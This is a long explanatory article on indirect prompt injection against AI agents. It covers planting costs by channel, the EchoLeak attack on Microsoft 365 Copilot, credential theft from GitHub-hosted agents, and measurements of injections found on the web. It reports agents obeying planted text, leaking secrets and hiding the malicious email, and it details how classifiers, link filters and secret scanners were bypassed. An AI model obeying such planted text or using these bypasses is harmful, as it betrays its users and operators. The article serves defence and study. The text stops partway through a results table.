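# The near-zero cost of planting indirect prompt injections, and where defenders can raise it

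## How a planted text reaches an agent, and who pays at each step

An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker places in a web page, email, document or code repository so that an AI agent that later reads it does what the attacker wants instead of what its user asked for. An agent is a language model that reads outside content and can act with tools, such as a browser, a mailbox, a shell (a computer's command line) or a payment account. The attacker is neither the agent's user nor its operator (the company or person who runs it), and doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to put the text somewhere the agent will read it.

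In a direct prompt injection, the person at the keyboard types the manipulative request, for instance to get a shop's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. In an indirect one, that person is usually the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes the indirect form and demonstrates it on purpose-built test applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Indirect injections have since been found outside research demonstrations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) confirms 15,387 of them on 11,722 pages. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found one on a customer's computer, in a file aimed at OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

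### Why content can act as a command

A language model takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. The operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the web pages the agent has fetched and the model's own earlier reasoning all go into the same sequence. The software around the model inserts markers that label each stretch as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and a fetched web page gets the tool label. Developers train models to give these sources different authority, so that a model may use information from a web page but should not follow instructions in it.

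Models do not reliably use the labels to tell where a passage came from. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, the genuine markers cannot occur inside a web page, because the software turns any imitation into ordinary text, so a model could identify the source of a passage simply by looking back to the last genuine marker. Ordinary training doesn't force it to do so. In training conversations, the user's part nearly always sounds like a user, so a model that goes by tone is right about as often as one that goes by markers. Going by tone fails when somebody writes a web page that sounds like a user.

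Edelman and colleagues tested this by giving models everyday errands, from calendar management to climate control, and planting a second, equally ordinary errand in the first tool's output. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%) carried out the planted errand in more than 95% of trials. The set-up favoured the attacker, since the tools passed on the planted text without filtering any characters, and a harmless errand gives a model no reason to refuse. In AgentDojo, a public test environment where some of the planted tasks are plainly malicious, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of them when the user asked and 29.7% when the request was in a tool's output. It often refused, but the source of the request made almost no difference.

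Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal state. When they ran the classifier on text whose style and marker disagreed, its output followed the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the classifier found the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% where it found the most.

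Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database engine never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that this fix isn't available for language models because they don't distinguish instructions from data; there is "only ever 'next token'". Earlier, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Careful prompting and further training did not give the models one without making them less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the architecture to rotate the internal vectors that represent data, so that each token is marked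 as instruction or data from the start. Models built this way separated the two better. David C thinks a complete fix may never come.

### Five steps, from the wording to the payoff

For example, a shopper might ask an agent to compare three pairs of headphones, each around $100, and recommend one. The maker of the third pair adds a request to its product page for AI assistants to rank that pair first. The stakes are a few dollars, but the steps are the same when the planted request is for a password.

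| Step | Who acts | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write the text | The maker | The maker, once |
| Plant a copy | The maker | The maker, for each copy; the host of the page, for storage |
| Read it | The shopper's agent | The shopper or the agent's operator |
| Obey it | The shopper's agent | The shopper, who gets worse advice |
| Collect the payoff | The shopper buys, the maker sells | The shopper, through a worse or dearer product |

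The attacker pays the fixed cost of writing the text once, however many copies follow. Greshake and colleagues argued in 2023 that prompt injection took less technical skill and money than other attacks on machine-learning systems, and that the model would fill in the details. For example, when told to find out a user's name without raising suspicion, Bing Chat made small talk about work until it had one. Writing a text that works has probably become harder since, because developers have trained models to refuse crude attempts. The file that Forever Security found contained 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines. The firm's researchers attribute its success partly to that length and tone, since a short request to install the same malicious package is refused. Somebody had to write the file, or have a model write it, but attackers can reuse a text that works, and they usually do. Khodayari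 and colleagues found that 54 templates, meaning wordings that recur with small changes across many planted texts, account for 95% of the cases they confirmed.

An attacker plants a text by placing one copy of it where an agent may read it. The channel is the kind of place used, such as the attacker's own website, a comment on someone else's, an email or a repository. The marginal cost is what the attacker spends to plant one more copy, and it differs by channel. An attacker who already runs a product page spends only the time it takes to paste a sentence.

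The planted sentence can also be hidden, so that a person viewing the page doesn't see it but software reading the page's source does. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, demonstrated this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden from visitors. The tools he used to extract the page's text keep the words and ignore the styling, so white text on a white background came through like any other text. Two of the six instructions, one in a comment in the page's code and one in an image's description, never reached a model.

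Counting copies of a planted text can overstate how often agents read it. A reading is one occasion on which an agent takes a planted text into its input, and Saxton's two lost instructions had no readings, however often his agents opened the page. About 70% of the texts that Khodayari and colleagues found are in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Some tools drop these parts and some pass them on. Bing Chat took in instructions from comments when Greshake and colleagues tested it.

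When the text does get through, the agent has fetched it while running the shopper's errand. Greshake and colleagues called this passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves the text in place and the victim's system retrieves it. The shopper, or a company that sells the agent at a flat monthly price, pays for the computation over every token on the page, including the planted sentence. The maker pays for serving one page view, which it wanted anyway. Some planters' only aim is to run up the reader's bill. Google reported in April 2026 that a sweep of archived web pages had turned up a site that tries to lure AI readers to a page that streams text without end.

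Passive delivery works only if the agent picks the page. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious text in 11 standard document collections, using systems that search a collection and give the model only the few best matches. Ordinary questions never retrieved the malicious text because the genuine documents matched better. Adding a computed prefix of as few as ten tokens lifted it into the top results almost every time, for a small fixed cost of as little as $0.21 per targeted question. The headphone maker avoids even this cost because its page already matches questions about headphones. This makes planting unusually easy for sellers, and Google's sweep found business sites with text asking AI assistants to promote them over others.

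The agent then either obeys the planted text or doesn't, and the success rate is the share of readings that end in what the attacker wanted. In the trials of Khodayari and colleagues, it peaked at 8% with smaller models that received the page as plain text, and it was far lower when the page kept its structure. A low rate hurts the attacker less because the shoppers and their operators also pay for the readings that fail.

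A successful injection can also produce output that looks ordinary and correct. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave the assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that existed only in the file's hidden text. Both noticed something odd about the document but still solved the sixth question correctly. A shopper who gets a tidy comparison with accurate prices has just as little reason to suspect anything.

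When planted text promotes a product, the attacker's payoff from one success is the profit on a sale. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that planted text made a camera 2.5 times as likely as a comparable product to be recommended by an AI search engine. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) estimated the monetary value of a milder kind of influence. They had models choose between two matched products, added one sentence of sales talk to the first, and raised its price until the models picked it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence or framing that won at least 95% of choices at equal prices were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price.

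None of those sentences was an instruction. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is a claim, so it falls outside the definition of an injection even when it influences the agent just as much. If a defender removed every instruction from every product page, sellers could still plant claims like this one.

After planting the text, an attacker often needs only a way to collect the gain. A seller already has one because it takes orders. Other attackers have to set one up. When Forever Security's researchers built their own file to steal a login token from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they needed a server to receive it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites that hide text to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, which require an account to receive the money.

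### One more copy, one more reader

The attacker pays one marginal cost to place another copy of the text and a separate one when another agent reads a copy already in place. With passive delivery, the second cost is close to zero.

To see why the difference matters to a defender, suppose an attacker spends $100 on the wording and 10 cents to place each copy, so a thousand copies cost $200. The attacker pays 2 cents per reading if agents read each copy ten times, and 0.02 cents if they read each copy a thousand times. If a defender manages to charge $1 for every copy, the total rises to $1,200, and each reading costs 12 cents in the first case and 0.12 cents in the second. The charge multiplies the attacker's costs by six in both cases, but if each reading earns five cents, only the first attack becomes unprofitable.

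Email differs in that the attacker sends the text to the victim, which Greshake and colleagues classed as active delivery. Reaching one more reader usually takes one more message, so a charge per message would apply to almost every first reading. The charge would not cover later readings, because a message stays in the mailbox and an agent can come across it again with each new question. In one of Greshake and colleagues' tests, an assistant saved part of a planted text to its long-term memory, and the text influenced it again in a later session without the attacker sending anything more.

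Google wrote in June 2025 that its layered protections for Gemini raise the difficulty and expense an attacker faces. Alongside its April 2026 sweep, it warned that attackers weigh costs against benefits and that automation with AI agents is bringing the costs down. But the attacker pays only to place copies of the text, while the victim's side pays each time an agent reads one. If the attacker plants the text on its own website, there is also no intermediary host that could charge it. It is therefore unclear whether defenders can make planting more expensive at all, or can only deny the attacker any gain when an agent obeys.

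## What it costs to plant a text in each channel

An attacker with a working injection still has to put it where agents will read it. The attacker can publish it on their own website without anyone's permission. Every other channel relies on a place that somebody else runs, so the attacker needs an account there or an address to write to, and somebody else can delete the text.

Channels differ in how much money, how many accounts and how many minutes of work an attacker needs to plant one more copy of a text. The value of planting it also depends on whether the attacker can aim it at one victim, whether someone removes it so that the attacker has to plant it again, whether planting it leaves a trace that leads back to the author, and what the agents that read the channel can do. An agent that can only write summaries may mislead its user if it obeys the text, but it can't send the user's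 files to a stranger.

### The bill for each channel

An attacker who plants the text on their own website pays a registrar for the domain name and a company for hosting, or uses a free address from a hosting service and pays neither. Adding more pages costs nothing. Without a court order, only the host or the registrar can take the text down, and their account records are the main evidence of who wrote it. Targeting is harder because the attacker can choose the subject of the page, and so roughly who will be interested in it, but can't choose whose agent opens it.

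Posting a comment, review or product listing on someone else's site usually takes a free account and a few minutes. Unlike a new website, the host site already has visitors and agents reading it. The attacker can pick the exact page, such as the reviews of a rival's headphones, but still not who reads it. The site's moderators can delete the text, so how long it lasts depends on how soon they check. The host's records will include a commenter's account name and network address, and more about a seller, because the marketplace needs to know where to send the money.

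A social media post costs about the same. Planting text on a news site is harder or more expensive, because the attacker has to get it past an editor or pay for a press release or sponsored article.

Sending an email takes a free address and a minute of typing, and the attacker can aim it at one named person. A calendar invitation works the same way. The obstacle is the spam filter. By Google's own figure from June 2025, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware, but a single plain message without an attachment may not look like any of these. After delivery, only the recipient or their employer is likely to remove it. The attacker leaves behind the sending account and the technical record of the message's route.

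A single email can be enough for an attack to succeed. Chang and colleagues planted one among many genuine emails on the same subject, and a user then asked for a summary of that subject. In about 80% of trials, a system of several cooperating agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ran a script that sent out the user's SSH keys, which are login credentials for servers.

Planting text in a shared document or PDF costs no more than sending an email. The attacker can attach the file to a message or share it from a free cloud account, and can target a victim with a file they have reason to open, such as a job application or an invoice. Usually the victim has to ask an assistant about the file before any agent reads it, although Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may work without direct input from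 the user. The attacker still owns a file shared from the cloud and can change its text after the victim has looked at it.

On GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, anyone with a free account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change) in a public repository. This targets one project and leaves a public record of the account name and time. The project's maintainers can close or edit the contribution, and GitHub can suspend the account. A package (code that other projects install) or an agent skill (instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a task) takes longer to prepare, because it has to look useful enough to install. It reaches everyone who installs it, and the registry that lists it can withdraw it.

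Most of these entries have no price. Registrars, hosts and press-release services each set their own fees, so it makes more sense to name the type of charge than an amount. The prices researchers have measured are for preparation, such as the few cents Chang and colleagues paid to have a text retrieved. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that attacks agents in GitHub workflows, which are lists of steps that GitHub runs automatically when, for example, someone opens an issue. They paid $0.62 in model fees per workflow to trace how an outsider's words reach the agent and what the agent can do.

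| Channel | Cost of one more copy | Aim | Who can remove it | Trace of the author | Usual powers of the agents that read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own website | Nothing once the site exists; before that, domain and hosting fees or a free host | By subject | Host, registrar | Registration and payment records | Search and summarise; browser agents may also fill in forms or pay |
| Comment, review or listing | Free account, minutes | By page or product | The site's moderators | Account and connection records; a seller's payment details | As for a website |
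| Social or news post | Free account, minutes; a fee for a paid article | By subject | Platform or publisher | Account records | Search and summarise |
| Email or calendar invitation | Free address, minutes. Being found: from $0.21 per targeted question (Chang and colleagues, January 2026) | One person | Spam filter, recipient, employer | Sending account, message route | Read mail, files and chats; some can send |
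| Shared document or PDF | Free account or none, minutes. Being found: as for email | One person or office | Recipient, file host | Owner's account, file metadata | From one file to everything the user can open |
| Repository issue or pull request | Free account, minutes. Tracing one workflow: $0.62 and 481 seconds (Fendley and colleagues, May 2026) | One project | Maintainers, GitHub | Public account name and time | Run commands, hold keys and access tokens, change code |
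| Package or agent skill | Free account; longer, to make it look useful | Whoever installs it | Registry | Publisher's account, version history | Run commands with a developer's access |

### The same price for very different powers

Planting one more copy costs about the same in every row, but the last column ranges from writing a summary to changing a company's software. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: it can read private data, it takes in text from outsiders, and it can send data out. A search assistant that reads product reviews takes in outsiders' text but often has no private data beyond the user's question, so an attacker can do little more than tilt its recommendation. A mail assistant can read the whole mailbox, and a repository agent may have the credentials for publishing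 the project's code. A stranger can get a text to either one for about the cost of sending a message.

An email or an issue reaches a better-equipped reader than a web page does, but it reaches fewer readers, because each email goes to one mailbox and each issue to one project. An attacker who wants credentials may need only one reader.

The division is only approximate. A coding agent with a shell also reads web pages when it looks up documentation, and a browser agent may have its user's bank open in another tab while it reads a comment thread. A planted page can reach such agents too, but the attacker can't tell in advance whether it will. With an email or an issue, the attacker has a much better idea of what the agent reading it can do.

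What AI tools can do also varies within a channel. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,033 add-ons that projects use to bring AI into their workflows. Only 160 could take actions such as running commands or editing files. Another 572 passed text to a language model and returned its answer, and the remaining 301 did not use a language model.

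But an answer can have effects when a script acts on it. Wang and colleagues describe an example from the repository of OpenAI's Codex. An agent reads each new issue and replies with a list of labels, which a script then applies with permissions that the issue's author doesn't have. By influencing the answer, the author influences what the script does, even if the agent never uses a tool. Only a few labels are at stake here, but the stakes would be much higher if a script used the answer to decide what to publish.

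### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files and Teams chats and giving a language model the best matches. Outsiders can't query it, but they can email the employees who do. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the security firm Aim Security's research group, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account.

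The email first had to get past a Microsoft classifier that looks for injections. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot, AI or assistants, so the message read like an ordinary office request and the classifier let it through.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. The researchers couldn't know what an employee would ask, so they wrote one long message in sections, each under a heading on a common office topic such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. Retrieval systems often cut long texts into pieces and search the pieces separately, so each section could match a different question. Many short emails would have had the same effect but required sending more messages. The researchers also considered a more precise method, which spreads altered copies evenly over the range of possible questions. That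 method depends on the software Copilot uses to match texts to questions, and Microsoft doesn't publish the details of that software.

The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive item in view into the web address of an image. Copilot normally strips outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. When the chat window displayed the answer, the browser tried to load the image, and the request would have carried the item to the attacker's server if a browser rule had not limited images to approved domains. The group first got around the rule through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but this worked only if the victim accepted an invitation. Then they found a Teams service on the approved list that would fetch any address it received, so the victim no longer had to do anything. The group also wrote in the email that it should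 not be mentioned, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the answer.

The attack required no click, but the victim had to ask Copilot a question. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the victim occasionally uses Copilot at work, so the attacker sends the email and waits. The attacker also couldn't choose the data in advance, because Copilot could leak only what was in its context at that moment, including the conversation so far and any files it had fetched.

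Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and on 11 June the flaw was listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers did not need to install anything. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had harmed no customers. He adds that, as far as the group knows, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

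Most of the work in EchoLeak was finding a gap in each of four safeguards, which took specialists. After that, reaching another victim would have taken only one more email, from any address. Microsoft made the exploit useless against every customer at once by changing its servers, about four months after Aim Labs reported the problem. An attacker who had found the same gaps could have used them until then.

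### The agents on GitHub

Many projects now have an AI agent review pull requests or sort issues. GitHub's automation service starts the agent, passes it the text and runs it with credentials that the maintainers have stored for it. On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three such agents. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his post.

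Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code for weaknesses, copied the title of each pull request directly into the agent's prompt. Guan opened a pull request with instructions in the title. The agent ran the commands, and the tool posted the output, including credentials, as a security finding under the pull request. The output also went into the automation log, where an attacker could collect it without leaving anything visible in the discussion.

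Google's Gemini CLI Action read the titles, bodies and comments of issues. Guan and his collaborators opened an issue with a manipulative title and pushed further in the comments until the agent posted a public comment containing its own Gemini API key, which lets whoever holds it use Google's models at the owner's expense. The maintainers could also see the comment and cancel the key.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was better protected and took more work to attack. It starts only when somebody on the project assigns it an issue, so Guan wrote a harmless visible request and hid the real instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display. GitHub had also put three safeguards around the agent. The first removed secrets from the environment where the agent ran commands but left them in the surrounding program, where the commands could still find them. The second scanned for credentials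 but did not recognise them in a different encoding. The third was a firewall that limited outgoing connections but had to allow those to GitHub, so the agent delivered the credentials as a file in a new pull request.

In all three attacks the stolen data came back through GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server, only a free account and the time to find the wording.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic classified the flaw as critical, paid Guan $100 and blocked one of the commands he had used. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. GitHub, which had first closed the report as a known issue, paid $500 and called the cause an architectural limitation. According to Guan, Anthropic replied that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan told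 SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool should still work in principle with new wording, though he had not attempted a full bypass, and that the Gemini agent had all the same tools as before. If he is right, Anthropic's and Google's fixes only require the next attacker to reword the text, and planting each copy takes no more effort than before.

The weakness extends beyond these three popular tools. Fendley, Guan and colleagues collected 112,568 workflows from active projects and report that their tool could hijack 4,174 of them. In most of the cases they list, the agent leaked credentials. Wang and colleagues used a different tool on 13,392 workflows with AI add-ons and confirmed 496 that an outsider or a low-privilege contributor could exploit. Only 21 of the 1,033 add-ons let a project control who may call them. Both shares are 3.7%, but they aren't comparable, because the first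 study included any active project with automation and the second only workflows with AI add-ons.

Fendley and colleagues ran their attacks on private copies of the workflows with fake credentials, so some of the 4,174 may be safer in their real setting. For example, Guan notes that GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from pull requests from outsiders' copies of the code, although projects can override this and some do. *GitInject* (2026) reports live tests with agents from four providers and identifies configuration files as the central weakness. An agent may take its guidance from files in the repository, and in these attacks it accepted an outsider's version before any maintainer had approved the change, so an attacker only had to open a pull request to gain the operator's authority.

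Some attacks have gone further than leaking a key. Wang and colleagues describe Clinejection, a case that the security firm Snyk analysed. In that attack, the text of an issue set off a series of steps that ended in the project's release process and made it possible to publish an unauthorised package.

### Costs that a price list leaves out

Before planting anything, an attacker has to find out whether an agent reads the channel and, if so, which one. On GitHub this is mostly public. The workflow file in an open repository names the agent and the event that starts it, and Fendley and colleagues' tool took 52 seconds on average to check one workflow for a route from an outsider to an agent. At that rate, one machine could check all 112,568 workflows in 68 days, and a hundred machines could do it in about 16 hours. An outsider generally can't see whether a company uses Copilot, but sending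 an email takes so little effort that they can guess. The owner of a website can look for visiting agents in the server's log. Someone who leaves a comment on another site has no such log, and can't tell whether no agent read the text or an agent read it and refused.

Testing is also cheaper where the target is public. Fendley and colleagues could test their attacks out of the maintainers' sight because anyone can copy an open repository. Tracing one workflow took 481 seconds and $0.62 in model fees, which comes to about $2,600 for the 4,174 workflows they could hijack. That total excludes any workflows they traced without success and the last, most expensive stage, in which a model rewrites the text until the attack works. Of the targets that reached that stage, 90% took less than an hour.

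The rehearsals were useful mainly for learning about the target. The complete tool succeeded on all nine combinations of workflow and model, averaging between two and six attempts. A version that had to work out what starts the agent failed on eight of the nine, and a version without a list of what the agent's tools could do failed on four. Two methods that search only for persuasive wording completed the attack only in the one workflow that put few restrictions on its agent's tools. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may take more attempts to compromise.

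An attacker can't copy Copilot in the same way. They would need a subscription and their own test company, and would still have to guess at the internals, as Aim Labs did. Test results also become outdated. Gavish describes how Google can block a new attack on Workspace by changing a configuration, which is quicker than retraining a model. The attacker finds out when the text stops working.

An attacker also gives up the reward for reporting what it finds. For the three GitHub flaws, the rewards totaled $1,937, which is unlikely to tempt someone who has a buyer for the credentials.

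The risk of being identified is the hardest of these costs to quantify. An email address or a GitHub account can be disposable, but an attacker who steals data needs somewhere to receive it. In EchoLeak that was a server whose address had to be in the email, where an investigator could find it. In the GitHub attacks it was a comment, log or file on a site that records each account's actions. However, a victim who notices nothing won't investigate, and Reddy and Gujral point out that the target of EchoLeak would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

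The headphone maker can hide its sentence from shoppers but not its own name, because the sentence only helps the company if it names the product. A credential thief risks far more if identified, but they can work from an account they never intend to use again.

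## What has been found planted, and how well it works

If planting one more copy takes a few minutes at most, the web could be full of planted texts. To check, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is one site name, such as shop.example.com).

The search used 3,963 phrases typical of injections, collected from earlier research and expanded by swapping in synonyms. It returned 27,860 matches. Some came from tutorials and news articles that quote such phrases to explain them, so two reviewers sorted the matches by hand, labelling them in groups where the wording and context were similar, and kept 12,075 as real instructions to a machine. The other 3,312 confirmed cases come from Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan internet addresses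 directly and so find servers that no page links to.

Only the Common Crawl data can show how common planted texts are, because the Censys and Shodan data include only records that contained one of the phrases. In Common Crawl, 9,676 pages carried a planted text, or about one in 124,000. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one about every three and a half years.

Agents don't open pages at random, and someone planting an injection can choose a subject that people ask about. But planted texts are rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and cluster on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job boards, web hosts and shops are exceptions, with raised rates even near the top of the ranking.

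### Who plants the texts, and what they ask for

Of the planted texts found in Common Crawl, site owners put 80.6% on their own pages. More than half of these are in HTTP headers, the information a server sends ahead of a page. Another 17.6% of the total are in material that platforms host for other people, such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and the remaining 1.8% (220 texts) are in users' comments.

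Comments make up a much larger share when we count hosts instead of texts. The owners' texts are on 179 hosts, the listings on 25 and the comments on 81. An owner's host carries 54 copies on average, and a host with planted comments carries fewer than three. This fits the difference in effort, since an owner can put the text on every page by changing one server setting, while a commenter has to post each copy.

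To work out what the planters wanted, two researchers grouped texts with similar meanings and labelled each group. A text can have more than one label, so the numbers below add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Planted texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the software that reads the page | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
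| Replace the agent's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive texts request useless output, such as random numbers or one word repeated millions of times. Only 157 contain a command that would delete files or a database. The people who plant these texts often don't want AI companies to collect their writing. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts in the study must carry both disruptive and protective texts, and some texts are both, forbidding the use of the page for training and also requesting random numbers.

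The texts meant to detect AI visitors work as traps. For example, a recruiter may ask any AI that fills in the application form to include a particular phrase, then look for that phrase in the applications. These texts count as indirect prompt injections, but few people would call the recruiter an attacker.

The headphone maker's sentence would be one of the 1,521 promotional texts, which make up about a tenth of the total. Only 13 texts seek data. Nine of them ask for the agent's confidential instructions, and four ask for secrets such as access keys.

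People who plant injections mostly copy existing text. The texts found fall into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of cases. The most common, a request for random numbers, occurs 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another occurs on 1,018 hosts, with almost exactly one copy on each, which suggests that about a thousand site owners took it from the same source. But the search used known phrases, so it mainly found texts that resemble known ones. This biases the results towards high reuse, and also towards the finding that 99% of the texts tell the model to drop its task.

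### How long the texts stay

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from about three months earlier, 93.1% already carried the planted text. The share was 77.3% for copies from six months earlier and 65.8% for copies from a year earlier.

This isn't quite a survival rate, because the researchers started from pages that had a planted text in October 2025 and worked backwards, which left out any text removed before then. The texts looked less durable when the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026. About 34% of those in the body of the page (as opposed to headers, comments and metadata) had gone, often because a listing had closed or a form had changed.

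The two results are compatible if how long a planted text lasts depends on the channel. A site owner's header stays until the owner changes it, and nobody else has a reason to object. A text in a job advert disappears when the employer fills the job, so whoever planted it has to do the work of planting it again in the next advert.

### Payments, deletions and a fake advert

Google also scanned Common Crawl. It searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, had its Gemini model judge whether each match fitted the rest of its page, and finished with a human review. Besides the promotional texts and the endless page described earlier, it found pranks, such as a request to change the assistant's tone, and some harmless guidance from authors on how to summarise their articles. A few texts were meant to extract data or delete the reader's files, and most of these looked like experiments by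 individual site owners. Google did not see significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the monthly editions, which range from two to three billion pages. One rise over three months is weak evidence of a trend, but it's the only published measurement of change among these scans.

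Security firms have published individual cases, which reveal more about the planters' methods than about how many planters there are. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, lists twelve cases from the group's monitoring data. Several seek money, with one asking the agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to buy running shoes, and a third to subscribe to a paid plan. Others contain commands to delete a database or crash the machine. Unit 42 grades severity by what the planter wanted, so an order to delete a database rates as critical even if an agent is unlikely to obey it.

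The most elaborate text Unit 42 describes was on a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. It told AI systems that check adverts to approve the page. The page's source contained 24 attempts, some labelled by technique. Some of the text had a font size of zero, some was in code or in several languages, and a script added more after the page had loaded. Adding another attempt takes almost no effort when the attacker already controls the page, and one success would be enough. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a text has fooled a deployed ad checker.

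Unit 42 also gives percentages without totals, and they differ greatly from those of the larger study. It puts data destruction at 14.2% of aims, while Khodayari and colleagues' 157 destructive commands are about 1% of their texts. It lists 37.8% of its hiding methods as text in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of their texts were invisible. The two collections were gathered in different ways, and neither should be taken to represent the whole web.

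*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten texts that the security firm Forcepoint found on live sites by searching for four common phrases. They include the same PayPal request, a donation scam, a command to delete what looks like a backup folder, and an attempt to send an agent to a site's administration page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* calls several of the ten fairly innocuous. In one, a blogger asks AI assistants to credit him, recommend his consulting and mention cows. The text that asks for a secret key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the term in hacking contests for a hidden string that players have to find, so it may belong to a puzzle.

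Sewani takes the same wording appearing on several domains as a sign of organised tooling, but it could equally come from people copying a joke. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse and say their data show no coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

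The security firm Zscaler has come closest to finding one. Its researchers describe a scam that uses a fake documentation site for a Python library, a ready-made piece of code that programmers install. The scammer has pushed the site up the search results, and hidden text on it presents a $3 licence as the fix for an error message. An agent that pays by card or cryptocurrency gets a made-up key in return. Human developers can see the same payment options. Ten repositories from one GitHub account link to similar sites that use the same trick under other covers, from visa applications to restaurant bookings.

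The cryptocurrency account had received payments, but only for larger sums than this site requested, so they probably came from something else. Card payments would not appear in that account. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, a July 2026 entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. However, the entry labels that summary as AI-generated, and Zscaler's findings don't show any losses.

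The second campaign Zscaler describes imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text tells AI assistants that the fake address is the official one and should come first in answers to questions about DeBank. The attackers would presumably profit later, when people follow the recommendation and try to log in.

The lists overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Zscaler's ten sites include the running-shoe page from Unit 42's list, and Unit 42 and Forcepoint both count the $5,000 request. All three firms sell products that they say detect these texts, which gives them a reason to present the threat as urgent. Others can check the listed sites, so this incentive casts more doubt on the firms' conclusions than on their examples.

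### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of their texts, each worded differently, and gave the pages containing them to 13 models. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, which keeps only the words; HTML, which also includes the page's code; the raw response, which adds the headers the server sent; and a snapshot, which describes the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read every answer from the 5,200 runs.

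The model's only task was to summarise the page. It had no tools, so the worst it could do was write something the planter wanted. This kind of result shows whether planted text can control the model's answer, but not whether it would make an agent send a payment or delete a file.

| Models | Runs | Obeyed the planted text | Failed to give a usable answer | Pointed out the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
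| Small | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
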